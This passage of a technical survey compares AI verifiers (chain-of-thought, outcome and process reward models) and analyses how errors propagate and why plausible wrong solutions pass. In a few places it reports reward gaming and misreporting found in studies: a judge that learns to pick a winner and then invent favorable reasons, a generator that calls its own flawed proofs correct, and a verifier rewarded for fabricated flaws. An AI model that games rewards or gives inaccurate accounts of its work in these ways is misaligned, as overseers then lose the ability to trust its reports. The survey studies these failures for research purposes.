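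The Yes/No and chain-of-thought verifiers differ in two ways. The chain-of-thought verifier writes before it answers, and it has also been trained on thousands of explanations that weren't in the Yes/No verifier's training data. Those explanations might have improved its ability to recognise errors even when it answers immediately. To test this, one could train a verifier on written checks and then ask it for an immediate verdict. If it did much better than the ordinary Yes/No verifier, part of the chain-of-thought verifier's advantage would come from the training text, and a verifier could have that part of the benefit without writing anything before it answers.

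### Four verifiers across fourteen subjects

All of these results come from mathematics and word puzzles, where a check can redo the calculation. Checking an answer to a law or history question has to rely on what the model knows, so Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of verifier on MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects include law, health, philosophy and engineering.

Two of the four verifiers, the ORM and the PRM, return numbers. The third, a chain-of-thought verifier like that of Zhang and colleagues, gives one verdict on the whole solution. The fourth, a generative PRM, learns to write a verdict on each step, stop at the first wrong one, and then answer "Yes" or "No" for the whole solution. All four started from the same open models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length.

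For the 14 subjects, the training set had 5,750 questions and 84,098 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the test set had 2,063 questions and 248,836 solutions. The generative verifiers averaged 10 checks per solution on these subjects and 16 in mathematics. The ranking changed between the two settings:

| Verifier | Best-of-N in mathematics | Best-of-N across 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought verifier | First, by a small margin | First |
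| Generative PRM | Second | Not competitive |
| PRM | Third | About equal to the ORM |
| ORM | Fourth | About equal to the PRM |

In the mathematics column, which covers GSM8K and MATH problems, written checks did best, followed by step-by-step scoring and then scoring with a single number, as in earlier work. The smallest ORM, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse on these problems than a plain majority vote. Across the 14 subjects, the chain-of-thought verifier did best overall and was not notably behind the others in any subject. It also did best when four other models wrote the solutions, ranging in size from SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

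The PRM's weaker results outside mathematics fit those of *VersaPRM*, which found that existing PRMs perform poorly in other fields and that training one on synthetic data from many subjects brought consistent gains. Lee and colleagues reused that data and added a comparison that *VersaPRM* lacked, with outcome verifiers trained on the same solutions. They attribute the PRM's weakness to label errors and long solutions, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPRM*, point to the scarcity of training data in other fields and the tendency to learn domain-specific facts.

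Noisy labels can explain only part of the result. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in the mathematics data, the ordinary PRM got much worse but the generative PRM held up well. Its failure on the 14 subjects seems to come more from the filter, which kept a check for the chain-of-thought verifier if it matched one label, but kept a check for the generative PRM only if it matched the label of every step up to the first error. The researchers sampled four checks per solution, or about 336,000 for each verifier. After filtering and balancing, 171,780 remained for the chain-of-thought verifier and 94,156 for the generative PRM. Long solutions offer more chances for a mismatch, so the stricter filter removed more of them, and the generative PRM trained mostly on solutions shorter than those in the test.

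Written checks also helped when training data was scarce. Lee and colleagues trained separate verifiers for each subject, using at most 500 questions per subject and only 81 for history. The ORM and the PRM did far worse than their counterparts trained on all subjects, while the two generative verifiers lost only a little accuracy and sometimes gained some. This suggests that writing a check lets a verifier use the underlying model's existing knowledge, while a verifier that outputs a number has to learn more of the task from its labels.

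The experiment is the most closely controlled one described here, but it has the same kind of gap as the earlier one. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than twice the size of the largest verifier, wrote the training checks. The generative verifiers therefore learned from a stronger model's explanations as well as from the labels, while an ORM cannot use such explanations. The multi-subject results also come from a single training run, and they may not carry over to open-ended answers because every question was multiple choice. In a revised version, Lee and colleagues recommend the chain-of-thought verifier for mixed or changing subjects, but note that it is slower than a verifier that returns a number.

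### Do stronger models gain as much?

Zhang and colleagues found an advantage for written checks at all three model sizes they tried, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues extended the result to 14 billion. Frontier models are far larger and may spot in one pass many of the errors that a small model finds only by writing out a check.

More recent evidence comes from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*. They tested 27 models as judges of AI agents that operate computers, on 1,019 recorded attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop machines. Each judge read the agent's actions and stated reasoning along with the last five screenshots, then decided whether the agent had completed its task. Human annotators had already labelled every attempt. For four of the judges, the researchers compared a setting with less thinking, the extended reasoning that a model writes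 before its reply, to one with more:

| Judge | Settings compared | Accuracy with less thinking | Gain from more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking off, thinking on | 77.1% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Thinking off, thinking on | 85.8% | 0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Extra-high effort, maximum effort | 87.7% | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extra-high effort, maximum effort | 89.5% | 0.4 points |

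Better judges gained less from thinking. Sun and colleagues conclude that thinking makes up for the weaker models' limited deductive ability and does little for the best ones.

The table supports a narrower conclusion. The two Claude models were already thinking hard at the lower setting, so their rows measure the value of a little more thinking, which one would expect to be small. Only the Qwen rows compare thinking with no thinking. Even there, every judge was prompted to write a brief explanation before its verdict, so none answered the way an ORM does.

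Some of the differences are also tiny. A difference of 0.4 points on 1,019 attempts is about four verdicts. For comparison, running the same judge twice on the same input at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, or at least 60, though overall accuracy stayed stable.

GPT-5.5, the fifth judge, fits the pattern less well. It scored 89.0% at medium effort, 89.5% at high and 90.4% at extra-high. The gain of 1.4 points removed about one in eight of its errors, roughly the same proportion as for Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest judge in the table. A strong judge has fewer errors to correct, so a gain measured in points tends to look small.

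Judging a computer-use agent also differs from checking a calculation. If the screenshots and the agent's own account don't show whether a file was saved, the verifier can't find out by thinking longer. Longer thinking could help more when a frontier model checks a long proof, where everything it needs is on the page.

### Where a single number still wins

Scalar reward models, which return one number without writing anything, remain competitive at predicting which of two responses people prefer. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared many published reward models on three benchmarks that test this. They also introduced their own, Branch-and-Rethink, which compares two responses in two turns. In the first turn, it picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems with each response. In the second, it rereads the responses to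 check for those problems and chooses one.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14 billion parameters | 92.1% | 85.9% | 74.7% | 84.2% |

The scalar model leads by 3 points on RewardBench, a general benchmark, and trails by 15 on RM-Bench, which Jiao and colleagues describe as heavier on reasoning. This is consistent with writing helping most when a judgement depends on working something out. But the two models also differ in size, starting point and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing. It also measures how well the models agree with preference labels, not how well they recognise correct solutions.

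Small models don't always benefit from reasoning before they judge. JudgeLRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaged 64.3% across the three benchmarks, lower than all nine scalar models in the comparison. Among the earlier models, Jiao and colleagues see clear gains from reasoning only above 14 billion parameters, though the 8-billion-parameter version of their own model averaged 82.6%. Training may matter as much as size. Zhang and colleagues got useful written checks from a 2-billion-parameter model by training it on a narrow task.

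A model can learn to stop writing out its reasoning even when the reasoning makes it more accurate. Jiao and colleagues trained Branch-and-Rethink with reinforcement learning, penalizing each wrong choice and, more heavily, any departure from the two-turn format. Without the format penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and output only its choice, and its accuracy fell.

Writing more can also lower accuracy. In a test of the 14-billion-parameter version with one to four turns, accuracy peaked at two turns on all three benchmarks and declined with the third and fourth. Jiao and colleagues suspect that, after the second turn, the model starts to flag errors that aren't there or drifts from the original question.

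## How early errors carry through to the verdict

Papers on verifiers use the phrase "error propagation" for three different problems:

- A solution contains a wrong step, and its later steps follow correctly from that step.
- A verifier adopts the solution's way of setting up the problem, mistakes included.
- A verifier makes a mistake in its own written check and bases its verdict on it.

Wrong steps and borrowed framing can cause problems for any verifier, but only generative verifiers can also make mistakes in a written check.

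### A wrong step that later steps build on

In the streaming solution, the only wrong step is the $8 price for Hulu and Disney Plus. The total of $18 and the saving of $42 follow correctly from it, so a verifier that checks the solution line by line can catch the error only at that step.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, give a formal definition of a verifier that works this way. It is a function h that takes a problem x and the first k steps of a solution, and returns YES or NO:

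h(x, s(1), …, s(k)) = YES if step s(k) is a valid inference from x and the earlier steps, assuming that the earlier steps are correct

The verifier judges each step in order, in light of the steps before it. It accepts the solution if every answer is YES. Otherwise it rejects the solution and gives the first NO as the location of the error. After a faulty step, the definition allows either answer, because the assumption that the earlier steps are correct no longer holds.

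This freedom does no harm if the verifier catches the faulty step, since one NO is enough to reject the solution. If the verifier misses it, the definition doesn't require a NO on any later step. A verifier that follows the definition exactly and treats the earlier steps as correct will approve everything that follows from the mistake. Once it has accepted $8 for the pair, it will also accept $18 for the total and $42 for the saving.

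The definition also doesn't require a solution to finish the problem. A kennel solution that works out 21 kilograms a day and stops there contains only valid steps, so it passes. Balcan and colleagues point out that this omission matters more for a mathematical proof than for a plan in which each action only has to be safe.

The researchers call accepting a faulty step a soundness error and rejecting a correct one a completeness error. They treat soundness errors as more serious because a system can build on a mistake it has accepted, whereas after a false rejection it can ask the generator to try again. Retrying takes little computation if the verifier checks each step as the generator writes it. In best-of-N, the verifier sees only finished solutions, so one false rejection can rule out a whole correct solution. The researchers also give examples in which allowing just one more soundness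 error removes an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors, so avoiding every soundness error can greatly increase false rejections.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a step verifier wrongly rejects a correct step with probability a, and that its mistakes on different steps are independent. A correct solution with n steps then passes with probability

(1 − a)ⁿ

Now suppose that one step is faulty, that the verifier misses it with probability m, and that it judges all the other steps as it would in a correct solution. The faulty solution passes with probability

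m(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step and a 30% chance of missing the faulty step, the results are:

| Steps | Correct solution passes | Solution with one faulty step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

A verifier that accepts 98% of correct steps therefore rejects a third of correct 20-step solutions and almost two thirds of correct 50-step ones. To accept 90% of the correct 50-step solutions, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.2% of correct steps.

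The values in both columns fall at the same rate as solutions get longer. A correct solution is about 3.3 times as likely to pass as one of the same length with a faulty step, so length doesn't change precision when all the candidates are equally long. But when lengths differ, a correct solution with 79 or more steps is less likely to pass than a 20-step solution with a faulty step.

The independence assumption makes these figures rather pessimistic. False alarms probably cluster, because a verifier that misreads unfamiliar notation in one step will misread it again in the next. The share of correct 20-step solutions that pass would be 98% if all the false alarms fell in the same few solutions, and 60% if no two ever fell in the same solution. The 67% in the table is near the bottom of that range.

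### Longer solutions in practice

The PRM that Lee and colleagues tested scores a solution by its lowest step score, so it accepts a solution at a fixed cutoff only if every step clears the cutoff. The calculation above uses the same rule.

Part of their argument that length hurts PRMs is theoretical. Let Δ be the difference between the logarithm of the verifier's score and the logarithm of the ideal score. For a PRM and a solution with T steps, they prove that

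E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2γ)T

while for an ORM or a chain-of-thought verifier

E[Δ²] ≤ τ² + β²

The other symbols are constants, so the PRM's error must grow with length if σ² > 2γ, while the error of a verifier that judges the whole solution at once stays below a fixed limit.

The theorem for whole-solution verifiers assumes that the variance of their error has a ceiling that does not depend on length, which is much of what it appears to prove. An ORM scoring 50 steps in one pass might well get worse too, and the theorem gives no reason to think otherwise. The bounds also concern the size of the errors in the scores, whereas best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the solutions.

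The experiments give the argument some support. When Lee and colleagues sorted solutions into eight groups by number of steps, the yes-or-no verdicts of both PRMs got considerably worse with length relative to those of the ORM and the chain-of-thought verifier. They then looked at selection. For each subject, they compared the average number of steps with the verifier's gain over a majority vote:

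| Verifier | Correlation between length and gain |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought verifier | 0.40 |
| ORM | 0.32 |
| PRM | −0.06 |
| Generative PRM | −0.61 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53, positive or negative, before chance is an unlikely explanation. Only the generative PRM's correlation is that strong, and it has another possible explanation. The model's gain correlated just as strongly, at −0.63, with the mismatch between its training and test lengths, which resulted from the filter on its checks. The ordinary PRM, to which the theory applies most directly, shows almost no relationship. So length does seem to hurt step-by-step verdicts, but the evidence that it hurts selection is weak.

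PRMs also have trouble with solutions that correct themselves. A model might price the streaming pair at $8, then reread the word "each" in the problem and change the price to $16. The final answer is then right, but if the PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score, the correction can't raise the solution's score above that of the $8 step. The PRM's training doesn't cover such corrections either, because the labels stop at the first error.

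To test this, Lee and colleagues picked out solutions that had at least one wrong step and a correct final answer. These made up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with a label for each step. Both kinds of PRM did particularly badly on them. Increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the whole-solution verifiers but made the PRMs worse, possibly because a larger model learns more thoroughly that nothing after an error can be right.

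However, this selection rule also picks up solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, and a PRM is arguably right to reject those. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 15.3% were real recoveries.

The researchers also tested whether the whole-solution verifiers did well only because they had memorised the answers. They kept the last step, which contained the final answer, and replaced all the others with steps from other solutions. Performance dropped sharply, and more so for the 7-billion-parameter models. The verifiers evidently use the intermediate steps, even though they don't give a verdict on each one.

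### Judging inside the solution's framing

A verifier may miss a wrong step because the solution has shaped how it reasons about the problem. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses "error propagation" mainly in this sense. It suggests that language models have difficulty reaching the right verdict after reading a flawed solution because they are trained mostly on correct or nearly correct ones.

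The best measurement of something like this comes from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, short for "Solve-to-Judge". They gave several models the same problems in two forms. In one, the model solved the problem itself. In the other, it read two responses to the problem and chose the better one. They then calculated

P(wrong judgement | correct solution)

which is the share of the problems a model had solved that it went on to misjudge. If a model always used what it knew, this share would be zero. It ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across the models in their main comparison.

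In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, got the right answer when it solved the problem alone.

The model's next input included two responses. One correctly computed f(8) = 2 but then halved the original x-coordinate, which gave the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. The other gave the correct answer, 10. The model's evaluation credited the wrong response with adjusting the coordinates appropriately, rejected (8, 2) as not coming from "the given transformation steps", and selected 4. Its evaluation of the correct response relied on its earlier, mistaken premise that the problem was about rescaling a point.

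When Sun, Yu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, every model's judging accuracy rose to around 95%. These models evidently find it easy to compare a response with a known answer, but hard to work out the answer while someone else's attempt is in front of them. The researchers also trace the gap to models solving problems less well when they are judging.

Lucky guesses explain some of the gap. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question without having the knowledge to judge a solution to it. If 20% of the problems it solved were lucky guesses and it judged those at random, they would add 10 points to the gap. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also misjudged 33.7% of the problems it had solved from MATH, where a guess is rarely right, so luck can't be the main cause.

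The researchers then trained this model to write its own solution before judging. They rewarded it for a correct solution, for a correct judgement, or for both:

| Reward during training | Solved problems misjudged | Judging accuracy on problems with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Correct solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Correct judgement only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
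| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

The row for solutions alone shows that rewarding the model only for solving the problem made its judgements worse, so the model also has to learn to use a correct solution when judging. Even with both rewards, it misjudged about a fifth of the problems it could solve, possibly because it had read both responses before starting its own solution. Having the model solve the problem before seeing the responses would better test how much their framing matters.

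These figures come from choosing between two responses, one of which is usually right, so they don't translate directly into error rates for a verifier that scores one solution at a time. The models with the most detailed results are also small, at about 7 billion parameters.

A model is most likely to miss errors when it checks its own work, because it chose the framing itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, their paper on a system for writing mathematical proofs that DeepSeek released in November 2025. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

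### Mistakes in the verifier's own check

An early mistake in a chain-of-thought verifier's check can affect every later step, including the verdict. If a check involves 30 small calculations and the verifier gets each one wrong 1% of the time, about 26% of its checks will contain at least one mistake.

The effect of a verifier's mistake depends on whether the solution is correct. Suppose the verifier miscalculates the answer it expects. If the solution is correct, the two answers will almost certainly differ, and the verifier will wrongly reject it. If the solution is wrong, the answers will probably still differ, and the verifier will reject it for an invalid reason. The verifier will accept the wrong solution only if it reaches the same wrong answer, which is unlikely by chance but quite likely if it has adopted the solution's framing. Random slips should therefore lead mostly to false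 rejections, and adopting the solution's framing mostly to false positives, so averaging many checks should reduce false rejections more than false positives.

In an example in the appendix of *AgentV-RL*, a verifier rejects a wrong solution partly for an invalid reason. Two runners, A and B, start at a point O and run in the same direction along a straight track, B three times as fast as A. An observer stands at P, with OP perpendicular to the track. The task is to find the largest possible angle APB.

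Put O at the origin and P at (0, d). After time t, the runners are at (t, 0) and (3t, 0). With u = t/d, the angle satisfies

tan(APB) = (3u − u) / (1 + 3u²) = 2u / (1 + 3u²)

This is largest when u = 1/√3, where it equals 1/√3, so the answer is 30 degrees.

The candidate solution gives the distances from P to the runners as d − t and 3d − 3t. It applies the Pythagorean theorem to get d² = (d − t)² + (3d − 3t)², states that this gives d = t, and concludes that the angle is 90 degrees. The verifier sets up the right coordinates, finds the correct distances √(t² + d²) and √(9t² + d²), and points out that the solution's distances are wrong. That is a sound reason to reject the solution, and the verifier rejects it.

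The check also gives another reason, which is false, that both runners are at O when d = t and the angle is therefore undefined. By the check's own coordinates, the runners are then at (d, 0) and (3d, 0), and the angle is about 27 degrees. The error may come from the solution's formulas, d − t and 3d − 3t, which are both zero when t = d. But those formulas give distances from P, so they would put the runners at P, not O. The check also omits a simpler objection. Substituting t = d into the solution's equation gives d² = 0, so d = t doesn't solve it.

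The false claim did not affect the verdict here because the verifier already had a valid objection. If the solution had been correct, a similar claim could have been the verifier's only ground for rejecting it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues write that they summarised the original reasoning, which was long and hard to follow, while keeping the key calculations, so the error could have come from the summary.

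### Rewarding sound reasons

Training that rewards only the verdict can't tell the two reasons in the runners example apart. Shao and colleagues ran into this when they trained a verifier for proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was

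1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

provided that its output had the right format. If the experts gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gave it 0 earned the full reward, even if every flaw it listed was imaginary.

The researchers then checked the verifier's analyses too, a step they call meta-verification. Experts rated a set of these analyses on whether the problems listed existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give such ratings, and the researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. An analysis that gives the right score but lists flaws that don't exist now earns little or no reward.

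On held-out proofs similar to those in training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were only as accurate as before, so better analyses did not lead to better verdicts on such proofs. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so part of the rise may reflect what the meta-verifier happens to reward. New ratings by the experts would have been stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

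Meta-verification is more clearly useful when a verifier checks the same proof many times. More checks raise the chance of finding a subtle flaw, but also the chance that at least one check reports a flaw that isn't there. Suppose each check of a correct proof has an independent 5% chance of raising a false objection. With 64 checks, a rule that rejected any proof with an objection would reject about 96% of correct proofs. If a meta-verifier could dismiss 95% of the false objections, about 85% of correct proofs would get through.

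Shao and colleagues used a procedure of this kind to label new training proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times. The meta-verifier then reviewed each analysis that reported a problem several times, and a majority vote decided whether to uphold it. A proof got the top score only if the meta-verifier upheld no objections. If it upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

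They also applied the idea to the generator that had scored its own proofs too highly. It now writes a proof and an assessment of it, and the proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the assessment's for 24%. A worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if the generator calls it perfect and 0.24 if the generator accurately describes its flaws. Reporting an error therefore increases the reward, and fixing it increases the reward far more.

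Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tried something similar for human preferences, where there is usually no proof or calculation to check. They started from pairs of responses for which people had recorded a preference and their reasons. GPT-5 split the reasons into separate points. A judge model then had to list its own reasons, typically five, before choosing a response, and another model matched the two lists one to one. The researchers define a judge's rationale consistency as the share of the human points it recovers.

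Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the response that people preferred. The other response exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, and o3 noticed both faults. The reasons o3-mini gave included the preferred response's emoji and the phrase "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, but o3-mini did not count the characters. Of the four points that people had made, o3 recovered three and o3-mini recovered none.

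Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Their results show poor reasons behind correct choices, but they don't show any such intent.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The researchers trained one version of a judge to match human choices, and another with a reward that multiplied the correctness of the choice by the quality of the listed reasons:

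| Training | Human points recovered | Same, for creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24% | 18% |
| Correct choice only | 21% | 17% | 62% |
| Correct choice and matching reasons | 37% | 25% | 0.05% |

The version trained only on choices seems to have learned to pick a winner first and then write favorable reasons for it. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model then made choices that contradicted them.

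Unlike the DeepSeek verifier, the judge that learned from reasons also gave better verdicts. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, another test of judge models, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for the version trained only on choices. At least two differences between the studies may explain why only this judge improved. First, Wang, Liu and colleagues gave their judge extra information from people, namely the reasons. Second, they tested it on benchmarks from outside the training data, while Shao and colleagues measured accuracy on proofs of the same kind as those in training, where a verifier can do well by relying on patterns that would not hold elsewhere.

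Rationale consistency has limits as a measure of sound reasoning. A judge gets no credit for a valid point that the human annotators overlooked, and a judge that lists five reasons can't match all seven of a person's. The measure also concerns preferences, so it can't show whether a mathematical check is valid. The ratings in DeepSeekMath-V2 come closer to showing this, since they are based on whether the flaw a verifier describes is really in the proof.

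## Why plausible wrong solutions are accepted

A verifier should reject a solution if its answer or its reasoning is wrong. As an example of a wrong answer, suppose Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. Both numbers are odd in 25 of the 36 possible cases, and both are 2 in one more, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. When Zhou and colleagues gave this problem to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, its solution overlooked the case where both choose 2. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model serving as the verifier, missed the same case in its check, got 25/36 and accepted the solution, which is a false positive.

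*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer reached by invalid reasoning. A solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The same method would turn 12/24 into 1/4, but 12/24 equals 1/2.

Training on outcome labels lowers the score of the primes solution, which is labeled "wrong", and raises the score of the 16/64 solution, which is labeled "correct". More or better training on these labels can therefore make a verifier accept fewer wrong answers, but a verifier that matched the labels perfectly would still accept every solution that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning.

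### Where false positives come from

A wrong solution can look almost exactly like a correct one. GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem lists the right primes and correctly states that two odd numbers have an even sum, but it misses a case. A verifier that only checks for suspicious statements in the text may not detect the omission. CodeScaler's apparent preference for longer programs is a cruder example of relying on appearance.

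The same verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected a clumsier solution to the problem from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Llama correctly wrote that a 2 and an odd prime have an odd sum, but then added the probability of that case to the others and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen identified the contradiction and calculated 13/18 itself. So it could solve the problem, but it didn't do so when checking GPT-4o's more coherent attempt.

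A capable generator makes fewer mistakes and has probably avoided the obvious ones, so those that remain are harder for a verifier to spot. A verifier trained on text similar to the generator's may also be prone to the same mistakes.

A trained verifier is also limited by its training data, which contains only the mistakes made by the models that generated the solutions. If those models often confused units but rarely overlooked a case, the verifier has had few examples from which to learn to detect missing cases.

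### Fifteen models checking one another

To measure how these factors matter, Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, along with GPT-4o. Every model served as both generator and verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks:

- 2,347 mathematics problems, from sets such as GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME
- 1,196 questions from MMLU-Pro, to test knowledge
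- 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language, including logic puzzles and graduate-level science

Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct solutions across the models. They then chose eight of each model's solutions for checking, four correct and four wrong where possible. The verifiers had no special training and saw no reference answer. They wrote one check of each solution and ended it with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

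| Change | Share of correct solutions accepted | Share of wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | Rises steadily | No clear trend |
| Stronger generator | Rises slightly | Falls sharply |
| Stronger verifier | Usually rises, but less on easy problems | Usually rises, but less with strong generators |

Problem difficulty mainly affects how verifiers judge correct solutions, probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. Bob chooses from six balls, and the bags match again if he picks either of the two that share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, agreed that two of the six choices were favourable, but said the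 answer should be 1/5 and rejected the solution.

A simple model shows what this strategy would do by itself. Suppose a verifier solves a problem with m possible answers, gets it right with probability s, and accepts a solution only if the answers match. If all wrong answers are equally likely, and the verifier's are independent of the generator's, then

true-positive rate = s

true-negative rate = 1 − (1 − s) / (m − 1)

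If a problem has three options and the verifier never solves it, its true-positive rate is 0% and its true-negative rate is 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 25%, worse than a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard problems in ordinary language, some of which have three options, and explain it this way. Mathematics problems have so many possible answers that even a poor solver would have a true-negative rate close to 100%.

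The verifiers accepted many wrong solutions, especially from strong generators. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B as verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The verifier must often have followed the solution's reasoning or made the same mistake independently.

Harder problems can't explain this drop, because the comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, with one wrong solution per problem from each generator. Errors in the reference answers could explain a little of it, because when a reference is wrong, a strong model's "wrong" answer is more likely than a weak model's to be right. But about half the references would have to be wrong to account for the whole 51-point drop.

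A stronger generator can therefore leave a user with nearly as many false positives as a weaker one. Suppose that 40% of the weaker generator's solutions are correct and 80% of the stronger one's, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions from either. With the rejection rates above, the results are:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 40% | 80% |
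| False positives per 100 solutions | 19 | 17 |
| Correct after filtering | 65% | 81% |

The stronger generator makes a third as many mistakes, but the verifier catches so few of them that filtering adds only one point. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect on fairly easy mathematics problems, where filtering by GPT-4o narrowed the gap between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models from 10.3 points to 2.5.

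The researchers also tested two Qwen3 verifiers with extended thinking turned on. These caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, which verifiers without extended thinking did not do consistently. Both kinds had more trouble catching errors made by stronger generators.

### Does a stronger verifier always help?

Overall, models that solved problems better also verified solutions better, but the benefit depended on problem difficulty. On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% for all but the weakest verifiers. On easy problems, it again rose with ability, but verifiers with a success rate above 90% differed widely in accuracy.

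Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller verifier. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty with solutions from weak or middling generators. On the easiest and hardest problems, filtering by either verifier raised the share of correct solutions by at most 10 percentage points. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest generator, wrote solutions to the ordinary-language problems, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones, but Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct solutions.

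So a stronger verifier doesn't always help much. The researchers argue that the way current verifiers look for errors limits them more than model capacity does, but their results don't establish this. Filtering has little room to help on easy problems, where it can add at most 10 percentage points if 90% of the solutions are already correct. The researchers also note that catching a strong generator's errors may take a substantially stronger verifier, and the study had no such verifier for its strongest generators. Nearly all the verifiers were ordinary models from 2024 and 2025 without extended thinking, so the plateau may not apply to the frontier models of 2026.

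### What a verifier can learn about unfamiliar solutions

Experiments can cover only some combinations of generator and verifier. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies what a verifier can provably learn when the solutions it will judge differ from those in its training data. Like the later *Verify to Amplify*, the paper treats a verifier as a function that judges each step in light of the earlier ones. Training selects this function from a set H of candidates, and the theorems assume that H includes a perfect verifier.

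In the simplest case, the training data is a random sample of solutions, with the first error marked in each faulty one. The learner picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the sample. If the number of solutions m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier is wrong on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source. The reason is that a verifier with a higher error rate would judge all m training solutions correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The formula makes m large enough that probably none of the bad candidates survives. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, about 370 solutions are enough.

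This guarantee covers only solutions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If no training solution crosses out digits, two candidate verifiers that differ only in whether they allow it will fit the data equally well, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. If the original generator rewrites a step after the verifier rejects it, the revised solution no longer comes from the training distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover it either.

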